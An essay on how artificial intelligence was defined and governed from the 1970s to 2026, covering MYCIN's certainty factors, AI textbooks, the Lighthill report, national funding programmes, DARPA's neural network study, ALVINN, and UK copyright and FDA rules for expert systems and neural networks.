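MYCIN, the best-known product of Feigenbaum's circle, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, developed it at Stanford in the 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, the physician Stanley Cohen and others. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, which opens their later book about the system, begins by defining AI as the branch of computer science that deals with "symbolic, nonalgorithmic methods of problem solving". This defines AI by technique, and neural networks don't meet the "symbolic" condition because their knowledge consists of numbers.

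The program had two main parts. The knowledge base held the medical rules, about 500 of them in the last version. The inference engine was a general procedure for applying rules and contained no medicine. It mostly worked backwards from a question to the facts that would settle it, a method called backward chaining:

1. The engine takes a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, and finds the rules whose conclusions bear on it. One such rule concludes that there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. It requires that the culture came from blood, that the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of staining it), and that the patient has weakened defences.
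2. Each condition of the rule becomes a goal in its turn. If the answer is a laboratory result or a plain observation, the program asks the doctor for it.
3. If other rules can supply the answer, the engine applies those rules in the same way, and so on down the chain.
4. When all the conditions hold, the engine records the conclusion with its strength. It then tries the remaining rules, because several may support the same bacterium.

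A forward-chaining program starts from the known facts and applies whatever rules they satisfy. Backward chaining suited a consultation because every question had a purpose that the program could display. A doctor asked whether an infection began in hospital could type "WHY" to see the rule behind the question and which of its conditions were already met. Typing "HOW" displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, a companion program called TEIRESIAS helped the expert trace the chain back to the faulty rule and correct it.

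Keeping the rules separate from the engine also let engineers reuse the engine. Feigenbaum's group removed the rules on infections from MYCIN, added 55 rules on lung disease and called the result PUFF. They drew the rules from one specialist and 100 cases, then compared PUFF with a human expert on 150 new cases. Agreement ranged from about 90% to 100%, depending on the disease and on how strictly they counted a match. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. In an early evaluation of MYCIN outside the clinic, most members of an expert panel rated its decisions the same as or as good as their own in 90% of cases.

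### Why 0.6 and 0.5 made 0.8

Medical rules are rarely certain, and the specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules kept using words like "suggests". The developers therefore attached a number, called a certainty factor, to most rules. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, the engine combined them as a + b(1 − a). Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the second rule closes half of the 0.4 gap that the first leaves below certainty. The order of the rules makes no difference. *The Certainty Factor Model* explains that the engine multiplied the two factors when one rule's conclusion was another rule's condition.

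The result can't be read as a probability, because MYCIN's formula takes no account of how common the organism is. Suppose that 0.6 and 0.5 were the probabilities of *Pseudomonas* given each of two findings alone. If one patient in ten has the organism, the starting odds are 1 to 9. The first finding multiplies these odds by 13.5 and the second multiplies them by 9. If the findings are independent in the usual statistical sense, both together give odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93%. But if half of all patients have the organism, the second finding adds nothing, and the probability is 60%. MYCIN's formula gives 0.8 in both cases, which would instead be the chance that at least one of two independent events happens if their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5.

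Shortliffe began with probabilities, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter of the MYCIN book, recounts that the team gradually stopped interpreting its numbers that way and defended leaving out starting probabilities by arguing that any one of many possible organisms is unlikely in advance. That argument fails for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a probability of at least a half. The numbers also combined likelihood with danger. *Pseudomonas* got extra weight in burned patients partly because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics.

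This way of scoring evidence had some odd consequences. Suppose that each of three signs points to a diagnosis with strength 0.5. If a patient has all three, the diagnosis scores 0.5 when the expert has joined the signs with "or" in one rule, but 0.875 when the expert has written three rules. In the original version, one contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 could cut a conclusion's score from 0.999 to 0.199, just below the 0.2 cutoff at which the program disregarded it. After the developers changed the formula for conflicting evidence in about 1977, the same conclusion scored 0.99.

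Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital analysed the hidden assumptions behind MYCIN's certainty factors in 1976. David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) proved that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. Heckerman later wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Edward Shortliffe, who had developed MYCIN, and they recommended replacing the factors with Judea Pearl's probabilistic networks. The MYCIN team had known about most of the problems but kept the factors because the program's decisions were good and experts had to supply only one number per rule.

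The practice didn't quite fit the team's definition of AI as symbolic rather than numerical work, since about 440 of MYCIN's 500 rules included numbers. A few of these numbers came from published statistics, and experts estimated most of the rest. In 1981 Centor's group estimated the weights for diagnosing a sore throat from patients' records, but that was considered medical statistics rather than AI.

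### What students learned

Students learned the doctrine from a small number of books. In his *Communications of the ACM* column "How the AI Boom Went Bust", Thomas Haigh counted seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight of their authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely adopted textbook was *Artificial Intelligence* (1977) by Patrick Winston, director of MIT's AI laboratory. Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, but his book never mentioned connectionism.

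Elaine Rich's *Artificial Intelligence* (1983) gave neural networks two sentences. Rich wrote that of the many attempts to build learning programs from a random network, "none of them have met with any degree of success", and that she would therefore not discuss the approach further. This was too harsh even for 1983, since Rosenblatt's perceptrons had learned to tell letters apart in 1960, although nobody had got such machines to do much more.

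The definitions in these books did not require any of this. Rapaport quotes two from 1971. Nils Nilsson defined the goal of AI as building machines for tasks that normally require human intelligence, and James Slagle described the aim as behaviour that we would call intelligent in people. Rich defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things at which people are, for the moment, better. In 1983 people were much better than computers at recognising a face or a spoken word. Her definition therefore easily covered the problems that neural networks suited, but the chapters that followed left the networks out.

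One of the seven major textbooks on Haigh's list was not entirely symbolic, contrary to his statement. About half of Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 book on pattern classification and scene analysis teaches statistical classification, including the perceptron's learning rule. A student could therefore learn about perceptrons from a book that Haigh counts as AI. Duda and Hart later worked on expert systems, and Hart made his name in the field with PROSPECTOR, a program for geologists.

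Universities' official syllabuses moved the same way. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, published model curricula that Haigh uses as a rough guide to teaching:

| ACM curriculum | Place of AI |
|---|---|
| 1968 | One of 22 undergraduate courses, "artificial intelligence and heuristic programming", for master's students and undergraduates specialising in theory |
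| 1978 | A regular elective on knowledge representation, search and system architecture, with LISP in a core course |
| 1991 | One of ten subject areas for every student, with nine hours of lectures |

The 1968 committee called its AI course "essentially descriptive" and suggested surveying successful programs, which left a lecturer free to include almost anything. The 1978 committee named three topics, two of them from the symbolic programme. The number of American bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from 2,388 in 1970–71 to 15,121 in 1980–81, so many more students encountered the narrower version. It is uncertain how closely departments followed the recommendations. Haigh suspects that middle-ranking universities followed them most, because MIT and Stanford were confident enough to depart from them.

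Whatever the syllabus, a student taught from Winston or Rich would not have learned that neural networks were a live option.

### The case for rules

Encoding knowledge was a sensible choice with the data available in 1980, when little medical evidence existed in a form that a computer could read. PUFF's developers had 250 cases, far too few to train a network of any size but plenty to check 55 rules that a specialist already believed. The specialist had years of experience, so the program benefited indirectly from thousands of patients whose records nobody could have collected. According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook contained PUFF's rules at the time.

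The computers of the time were also too small for useful networks, but they could easily run a few hundred rules, which were enough to do useful work. Doctors could also check MYCIN's rules and reasoning, which few trained networks allow even now. For a hospital in 1980, MYCIN was therefore a better choice than a perceptron.

The approach did allow some learning. Feigenbaum's group built Meta-Dendral, which took the measured spectra of known molecules and searched for rules that explained them. Its rules rivalled those of the group's chemists. It also found new rules for one family of molecules, and a leading chemistry journal published them. The program learned from data, but people had fixed in advance the form its rules could take.

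The case is much weaker for knowledge outside narrow specialities. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly at the edge of their subject. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They proposed to fix this by writing down common sense too, which they estimated would take under a million entries and two centuries of human labour, spread over about ten years. Lenat's project, Cyc, now holds some 30 million rules but still cannot teach itself the rest by reading. Haigh writes that this is partly because building one consistent store of knowledge proved impossible.

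### Dissent

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of trouble. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that symbolic AI wrongly assumed people think by applying rules to facts. A rule applies only in suitable circumstances, and specifying those circumstances takes more rules for recognising them, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they are always in some situation, with a body, needs and habits that make certain things matter. He and his brother Stuart extended the argument to expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that beginners follow rules, but experts respond to a case because it resembles others they have met, so an expert pressed for rules will give a beginner's rules.

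Feigenbaum agreed with part of this. He wrote that an expert knows more than he is aware of knowing, and that PUFF's specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by diagnoses that followed logically from his own rules. He and Dreyfus disagreed about whether patient questioning could uncover the rest of what an expert knows. The evidence favours Feigenbaum on lung disease and molecular structure, where his programs matched experts on new cases, and Dreyfus on common sense. A network trained on examples avoids Dreyfus's regress because nobody has to state the rules. But it has no body or needs, so its success would not prove his positive account of human thinking.

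In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that AI researchers gave their programs tidy descriptions of the world, such as that a person can sit on a chair, and so did the hard part themselves. The hard part, he thought, was recognizing a chair in a patch of light and shadow. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move about and perceive than to get from there to human reasoning, so he inferred that reasoning was easier.

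Brooks therefore built robots in layers that connected sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but no part held a complete model of the room. These robots coped with ordinary offices full of moving people. Brooks rejected the physical symbol system hypothesis, but he also insisted that his work was not connectionism, so his criticism of the symbolic definition did not directly help neural networks. He expected reasoning to follow from good perception and movement, but his robots never came close to it. Language models later acquired considerable reasoning ability from text, with very little perception or movement, which is evidence against his view that those should come first.

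Researchers also argued openly about what AI was. Roger Schank, who worked on programs that understand stories, published "The Current State of AI: One Man's Opinion" in *AI Magazine* in spring 1983, and Alan Bundy of Edinburgh answered that winter with "The Nature of AI: A Reply to Schank". Rapaport recommends the exchange as a valuable discussion of the subject. It appeared in the same year as Rich's two sentences, which suggests that the nature of AI was less settled than the textbooks implied. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, later blamed the flamboyant names "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" for some of the unrealistic expectations around them.

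By 1990 some of the people who had narrowed the field were willing to widen it again. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky (1990) called neural networks and symbolic AI parts of the same enterprise. He blamed symbolic researchers for the rift because they had backed models that were too rigid and specialised. In his introduction to the essay, Winston described researchers who hoped neural networks would soon overtake symbolic programs and others who thought only symbols would ever work, and presented Minsky as holding neither extreme view. Winston's 1977 textbook had not mentioned the first group.

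## 1973–1993: what governments funded as AI

Governments provided most of the money for AI research in the 1970s, because computers were expensive and there were few AI products to sell. Officials' definitions of AI therefore mattered as much as those in textbooks. In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more grant applications labelled as AI. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had never worked in AI, to review the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey, with replies from critics, in the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

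### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill sorted the work by its long-term aim. Category A, advanced automation, covered work meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, translating, proving theorems or working out chemical structures. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system of people and animals, including simulated neural networks. Category B, the bridge between the two, consisted mainly of building robots. Lighthill used "robot" for any device that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so a chess program or a program that talked about toy blocks also counted.

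Lighthill thought advanced automation (category A) and computer-based research on the central nervous system (category C) were respectable subjects with little in common, since an engineer who wants a machine to read need not copy how the brain does it. The case for a single field called AI therefore depended on category B, the work meant to bridge the two, and Lighthill concluded that this attempt "is not succeeding".

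Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities that Lenat and Feigenbaum later hoped to slow with knowledge. A program with ten options at each step has a million possible plans of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Programs coped only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. The best chess programs played like a good English club player, using a formula that people had written for judging positions. Lighthill thought the intelligence in such a program was human and that the computer contributed only speed and reliability. Both he and Feigenbaum admired Dendral, the chemistry program, but Feigenbaum saw its stock of human knowledge as the way to build AI, while Lighthill saw the need for that knowledge as a serious setback to AI's larger claims.

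Lighthill's scheme had more room for neural networks than the textbooks of the 1970s did. He mentioned that studying networks for memory and classification might be valuable, and he counted pattern recognition as automation. But he put brain models and automation in separate categories and expected them to drift further apart, with automation moving closer to control engineering and brain models closer to biology. The neural networks that later succeeded instead used a loose idea from brain models for automation. He also thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach". By 1988 a program based on neural networks could recognise about 2,500 handwritten Japanese characters with over 92% accuracy.

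The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected to Lighthill's definition of the middle category, B. In his reply, he said that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to discover what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, and he doubted that the other two categories could flourish without it. His objection was reasonable, because Lighthill had described category B mainly by what it could contribute to the other two, and any basic science looks weak by that test. However, Lighthill also judged the work by its own aims and still found it disappointing. He correctly predicted that before 2000 nobody would build a general system that learned from a large body of knowledge.

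People disagree about why the council wanted the report. McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that it was meant to help the council decide on funding requests. Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a Communications of the ACM column, that it was meant to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. The published text doesn't show who is right, because Lighthill removed his comments on British research before it appeared.

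### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh thinks the "first AI winter" never happened. In the common story, this was a worldwide collapse of funding and interest from about 1974 to 1980, which Lighthill's report helped to bring on. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) still includes it in a short history of the field. Haigh points to the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, which doubled between 1969 and 1973 to about 1,241 and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. By then one in eleven ACM members belonged to it. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

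These figures measure interest rather than money, and a field can attract students while its best-known laboratories lose grants. Haigh accepts that some of those laboratories probably suffered, but he points to a different cause in the United States. In 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use, and the agency became DARPA, adding "Defense" to its name. Before that, it had given large sums to a few well-connected groups, mainly at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or fixed deliverables.

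Britain did have an AI winter. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that the research council cut its AI funding after Lighthill's report and that the field there took ten years to recover. So the usual story of a worldwide AI winter generalises from Britain and a few American laboratories.

### Three programmes

Japan prompted the return of large public funding in the early 1980s. Its government began planning its next generation of computers in 1979 and launched the Fifth Generation project in 1981, aiming to make AI a reality by 1992. Britain and the United States responded with their own programmes in 1983.

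| Programme | Money, approximately | Description of the intelligent part |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, to 1992 | More than 50 billion yen | Machines that draw logical inferences from stored knowledge |
| Alvey, Britain, from 1983 | £350 million over five years, from government and industry | "Intelligent knowledge-based systems" |
| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Expert systems, language understanding and vision, for military use |

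These sums also paid for chips, software and general computer research, so only part of each went to anything that its managers called AI.

The Fifth Generation project took the narrowest technical approach of the three. Its engineers designed computers to run programs written as statements of logic, and they measured speed in logical inferences per second. One inference is roughly one application of a rule, such as concluding that Ann is Carl's grandmother because Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father. A faster inference machine directly helps an expert system but does little for a neural network, which mostly multiplies and adds. The project's hardware and unit of measurement thus favoured one technique, whether or not anyone meant to rule out the others.

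Phillips cites a 1987 book by J. Marshall Unger, who suggested that Japan's main motive was that Western computers handled Japanese writing badly. If so, the choice of logic looks odd in hindsight, because neural networks were soon reading handwritten Japanese. Japan also funded research on the biological origins of neural networks, through a separate programme called Human Frontiers.

The Alvey programme's name for AI, "intelligent knowledge-based systems", came from the same British research council that had commissioned Lighthill's report. After almost a decade of caution, the council held a meeting on the subject in September 1982 and adopted its findings, which became one part of the programme. The new name may have helped to avoid the bad reputation of the old one. It was also narrower than Lighthill's AI, which had included character recognition and models of the brain. But Alvey had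 separate headings for speech technology, software engineering and chip design, so an applicant with a program that learned to recognise words could in principle have asked for money without claiming that the program contained knowledge.

DARPA described Strategic Computing mostly by the machines it wanted, including a vehicle that could drive itself and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Haigh explains in his Communications of the ACM column on the 1980s that the plan assumed existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. The plan gave officials no particular reason to look for other approaches to vision, though it did not exclude them.

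Some promoters of the programmes also stood to gain from them. Feigenbaum, who also co-founded three companies in the field, led the American campaign to treat Japan's project as an economic threat and called for a national effort on knowledge systems comparable to the space shuttle programme. Phillips judges that the fear of Japanese superiority was unfounded.

### XCON, Cyc and the collapse

The commercial case for expert systems relied heavily on one program, XCON, also called R1. Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) could order its VAX computers in many combinations, and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON to turn each order into a complete list of parts that would work together. Its first release had 480 rules, in a programming language developed with DARPA money. According to the textbooks and magazines of the time, XCON removed a long stage of checking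 and cut months from delivery times. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $100,000 each per year, they would have cost about $6 million, so the systems still saved money overall if DEC's estimate of the savings was anywhere near right. Most companies had no problem as large as DEC's to justify such a cost. Those that bought expert system software found they needed new experts to maintain it, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up salaries.

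The most ambitious project was Cyc, Lenat's store of common-sense knowledge. MCC, an American industrial consortium formed to counter Japan, took it on in the early 1980s. Haigh reports resources of 400 researchers and more than $500 million, though these figures probably describe the whole consortium rather than Cyc alone. He says Lenat estimated the labour at about 2,000 person-years, ten times the figure in Lenat's 1987 paper with Feigenbaum. When MCC began to fall apart in 1994, Cyc moved to a private company, which has continued to develop and license it.

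Some researchers expected trouble while funding was still coming in. At the American AI association's 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would fail because its autonomous vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would go out of business, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this unlikely, and said some people were already calling it the "AI Winter".

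DARPA gave up its main self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987. The Fifth Generation project ran to its planned end but missed some of its goals. Senator estimated that private investment in expert systems was about $1 billion a year in 1985, and the four best-known companies that specialised in building them have all since closed, sold up or been bought. Makers of specialised LISP computers lost their market to cheaper general-purpose machines. But DARPA's speech recognition work went well, and AI publications and funding in South Korea rose through the late 1980s.

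Senator gives several reasons why customers lost interest. Expert systems were brittle, could not learn, and were expensive to build and maintain. Software companies sold empty tools, but the main expense was filling them with knowledge. The programs also handled only a small part of most jobs. A doctor spends little of the day on diagnosis, for example, so a good diagnostic program saves little time. Rules remained useful, though, and database companies built them into their products. People in the industry told Phillips that programs stopped being called AI once they succeeded. Because some successes were no longer counted as AI but the failures still were, the collapse looked more complete than it was.

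DARPA's leaders also changed priorities, quietly dropping the Strategic Computing programme in favour of high-performance computing for large scientific problems, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned. "Numerical processing replaced logical processing as the defining goal," Roland and Shiman write. This moved public money towards the kind of arithmetic that neural networks need, but the officials had other uses in mind.

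### DARPA takes another look at neural networks

DARPA funded rule-based AI in the 1980s, but it did not entirely overlook neural networks. In the summer of 1987, a conference on neural networks in San Diego drew about 2,000 people. Jasper Lupo, an official in DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, asked for a national study of the subject. Bernard Widrow of Stanford led the study from October 1987 to February 1988. Its panels heard some 250 presentations, and the results appeared in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989).

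The study reported that DARPA had largely abandoned neural networks for symbolic processing after Minsky and Papert criticized the perceptron in their 1969 book, and that the field had then gone through "wilderness years" with little money. It probably overstated the book's influence, since researchers had begun to leave before 1969. But the study was written for DARPA, so its admission that the agency had turned away from networks is good evidence that it did.

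Lupo's foreword shows how little the definition of AI had changed. He named two mature advances in the history of computing, high-speed numerical processing and "knowledge processing (artificial intelligence)", and expected neural networks to be the next major one. He was an official who wanted DARPA to take networks seriously, yet he still placed them outside AI. The study also describes others who saw networks as an alternative to AI that might solve problems AI had not.

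The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to the panels shortly before his death, asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other methods did the same job. The evidence was modest. Of 77 applications that the panels heard about, only four were in use:

- a single artificial neuron that cleaned up voice signals in almost all long-distance telephone systems
- a program that identified risky loan applicants
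- a network that monitored a production line for fluorescent light bulbs
- an Intel device that recognised 100 spoken words

Several experimental networks matched but did not beat conventional methods. One learned to tell ten spoken vowels apart and made errors at the same rate as the best conventional classifier. Another used sonar to distinguish a metal cylinder from a rock on the sea floor. After training on 104 echoes, it correctly classified 90% of another 104, which is a small sample.

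The panels also said the results were small because researchers had built most of these applications on cheap personal computers, without funding. The study measured computing speed in "interconnects" per second rather than logical inferences per second. Each interconnect is one multiplication of an input by a weight and one addition. The available machines managed about 10 million per second, while a fly's nervous system was estimated to handle about a billion. The panels warned that without better hardware, the field would fall out of favor again.

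Researchers with careers in neural networks filled many of the study's panels, so it should not count as an independent verdict on the subject. They had an interest in recommending more money, although they also heard from Minsky and from specialists in computer vision. *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, in The Scientist, reported that the study recommended more than $400 million over eight years. That is about $50 million a year, or half the average yearly spending on Strategic Computing. DARPA responded more cautiously. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that the agency was about to announce a two-year programme of "seed grants".

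### ALVINN

By then DARPA was already helping to fund a neural network that could drive. Dean Pomerleau trained it to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon used to test self-driving systems. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) lists Strategic Computing among its funding sources.

ALVINN had three layers of units. The input layer received a coarse camera image of 30 by 32 points, a distance image of 8 by 32 points from a laser, and one signal that showed whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. Each of these 1,217 inputs connected to all 29 hidden units, and each hidden unit connected to all 46 output units, for a total of about 36,600 weights. One output unit indicated the brightness of the road, and the other 45 stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active steering unit.

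Photographs of enough different roads would have been hard to collect, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew artificial road images. It could vary nearly 200 features, including the road's width, curve and shadows. He trained the network on 1,200 of these images by backpropagation. On about 90% of new artificial images, it learned to give a direction within two units of the correct one, out of 45. The network then drove the Navlab for 400 metres along a wooded path on the university campus, in sunshine, at half a metre per second.

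That is slower than walking, and a conventional program at Carnegie Mellon had recently driven the same course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, on a faster computer. Pomerleau thought it mattered more that the network had learned in half an hour, whereas the conventional programs had taken months to develop and tune. This comparison slightly favours the network because it leaves out the time he spent writing the road generator. Pomerleau did not specify which features of a road ALVINN should detect. When he examined its weights, he found that after training on roads of one width, some hidden units responded to whole roads in particular positions. After training on roads of varying width, a typical unit responded to a single edge.

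A later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), describes a version that learned in under five minutes by watching a person drive. It could drive on unpaved tracks and on roads with several marked lanes, at up to about 20 miles per hour.

The Strategic Computing contract behind this work was titled "Road Following". The title named a task, so a network that followed roads fell within the contract as easily as a set of rules did, even though the programme's planners had expected success to come from existing methods. Pomerleau also lists the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation as sources of support, but does not say how much each funder paid.

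## 1978–2026: rules written for expert systems

ALVINN fitted its contract because the contract named a task. Lawmakers writing rules for intelligent programs could rarely name only a task, because a right or a duty has to attach to something definite, such as an author, a reason or a specification. They had in mind programs whose behaviour people had written down, where those things are easy to find. Three of their rules, on copyright, medical software and automated decisions, survive in some form in 2026. Trained programs fit none of them neatly, so courts and officials have given the old words new meanings.

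### An author for works without one

Under section 9(3) of the United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a text, picture or piece of music can have copyright even if a computer generated it "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The law treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as its author. That person holds the copyright for 50 years but has no moral rights, such as the right to be credited.

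The government had at first seen no need for this. Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, traces the idea through a committee report of 1977, a consultation paper of 1981 and a policy paper of April 1986. By then officials had identified three possible authors: the writer of the program, the supplier of the data and the person running the computer. They thought that ordinary law could choose among them, and that if none of the three had used any skill or effort, there was nothing worth protecting.

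Ministers changed their minds within two years. In November 1987 Lord Young of Graffham, the trade and industry secretary, told the House of Lords that this was the first copyright legislation in the world that "attempts to deal specifically with the advent of artificial intelligence". He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems with confidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes his speech and describes the rule as intended for statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems.

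The computer industry had lobbied for protection because, according to Ong in *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works*, companies feared that competitors could freely copy their programs' output, which would deter investors. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) uses archival records to show that the lobbyists had asked only for a separate right like the one in sound recordings, which rewards a producer's investment and does not require creativity. Parliament instead put computer output under ordinary copyright, which requires originality, and that choice caused much of the later confusion.

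The rule also assumes that somebody identifiable arranged for the work to be created. This was reasonable for a weather map in 1988, since one organisation would usually collect the measurements, run the program and employ or hire the people who wrote it. It was not much harder to apply to an expert system, whose advice followed from rules its makers had put there. Parliament seems to have worried less about the number of people involved than about the number of computers. In November 1988 the Lords agreed to delete "a" from "generated by a computer", and Lord Young explained in Hansard (1988) that it should not matter whether one computer did the work or several.

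Only one court has ruled on the section. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the maker of a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money accused two rival games of copying it. The player turned a knob to aim the cue and pressed a button to set the shot's strength, and the program built each picture on the screen from stored images of the table, balls and cue. Mr Justice Kitchin held that these pictures were artistic works and that their author was the programmer, Mr Jones, who had designed the elements and devised "the rules and logic by which each frame is generated". The judge wrote that the player had only played the game, contributing no artistic skill and arranging nothing.

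The judge did not have to decide whether the computer had generated the pictures, because Jones was the author either way. Nova lost anyway, since the rival games shared only general ideas with its own. The case is therefore weaker authority for reading "arrangements" as the programmer's work than its frequent citation suggests. Still, its reasoning suits programs made of rules, because whoever writes the rules decides in advance what the machine can produce.

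A rule written for expert systems suits trained programs much less well. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, after estimating it at $7,000 to $10,000. A French collective, Obvious, had fed 30,000 portraits to a publicly available learning algorithm, which then produced a series that included this picture. The code came from a 19-year-old, Robbie Barrat. Goold uses the sale to ask who the author is. Barrat determined how the program would learn but not what it would learn, the collective ran the training and framed the result, and nobody wrote a rule for drawing a face.

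With a general-purpose model, the user is another candidate for author. In March 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that for such a model the author "will usually be the person who inputted the prompt". The wording of section 9(3) has not changed since 1988, but the person treated as the author has shifted from the program's maker to its user.

The government's reading is hard to reconcile with *Nova*. Someone who types "a cat" has done little more than the player with the knob, while someone who types a page of instructions about composition and light may be an ordinary human author, in which case section 9(3) does not apply. The reading works only for people somewhere in between. It is at least practical, because developers mostly don't want the copyright. OpenAI told the government that it claims no copyright in its models' output.

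The section also conflicts with copyright's originality requirement. A text or picture must be original, which British courts now take to mean the author's own intellectual creation, with free choices and a "personal touch". A work without a human author can't easily meet that test. Goold argues that the section is therefore either redundant or unjustified. If a computer-generated work must be original, some person must have supplied the originality, and that person already has ordinary copyright. If it needn't be original, the law gives a monopoly over material that costs almost nothing to make. Reading "original" as merely "not copied" would avoid this problem, but Goold points out that the Act uses "not copied" as a separate test for sound recordings and films.

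The department mentions that the originality test has evolved since 1988, which might suggest that Parliament's rule was sound when it was made. Goold disagrees, because the older British test required skill, labour and judgment, which only people had. Goold seems to be right. The flaw existed before learning programs, which made it matter by producing so many works that might fall into the gap.

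*UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2022) describes a consultation in which the government asked whether the section struck the right balance. The government then left the section unchanged. When it consulted again between December 2024 and February 2025, it said it would prefer to remove the protection unless someone showed that it did some good. Of those who answered online, 78% did not want to keep it, though that figure mostly reflects how many artists and writers replied. Better evidence against keeping the protection is that hardly anyone could show that they used it, and few AI companies defended it.

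Some respondents opposed repeal. Only about a third answered a question about the effect on their own organisation, but 41% of those expected to lose something. In the written answers, many warned of confusion and preferred reform. Some suggested a right modelled on the one for sound recordings, which is roughly what the lobbyists had wanted in the 1980s, or a term of between two and ten years.

The department found "minimal evidence" that people use the protection or that it affects creativity. It will keep monitoring, but proposes to remove the protection unless evidence of its value emerges. Works that people make with AI as a tool would keep ordinary copyright, and AI-generated music and video would keep the more limited protection for recordings and films, so repeal would mostly affect text and images that no person really created. The United States and China have no such provision and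 attract more AI investment than Britain, which counts against Lord Young's argument about confidence, though Chinese courts have protected some AI images because of the user's prompts or later edits. No decision had followed by the autumn. In a letter of 13 October 2026 headed *AI and copyright*, the chair of a House of Commons committee was still asking which minister was responsible for the subject.

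### The FDA and the reasoning path

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and by the 1990s some of those devices contained expert systems or neural networks. The FDA warned reviewers about both in an appendix to its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (1998). It defined AI as the study of how machines may behave like humans "and other biological organisms", and treated the two techniques as equal products of that study. As late as 1989, a Pentagon official had described neural networks as something other than AI. The FDA's definition covered both techniques, and the only difficulty was how to check each one.

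Reviewers were to have the facts in an expert system's knowledge base verified and its rules checked for contradictions. The system was also supposed to show "the reasoning path followed by the software" for any conclusion, so that the user could judge whether the path was sound and whether the program had missed another one. MYCIN had let doctors see its reasoning in the 1970s, through its "WHY" and "HOW" commands.

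Neural networks, by contrast, were "difficult (if not impossible)" to qualify with traditional software engineering. The FDA defined verification as confirming that software meets its specified requirements. An engineer can check that a strep program adds one point for fever because that rule is in its requirements. A network that reads throat photographs has no written requirement for what pus looks like, so an engineer has nothing to check its weights against. The agency also noted that some networks could give different outputs for the same input at different times, whereas traditional methods relied on software always giving the same output.

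The FDA wrote a different test for networks instead of demanding a reasoning path from every program, which would have excluded networks without naming them. Designers had to justify their choice of network and training data, and explain how they stopped training before the network started learning irrelevant details. They also had to run the network on further data and test whether it had learned some peculiarity of the training set. For example, if a clinic had photographed all its infected throats under the same yellowish lamp, the network might have learned to recognise the lamp. The device should also show the doctor the raw data beside the network's output, so that the doctor could compare them.

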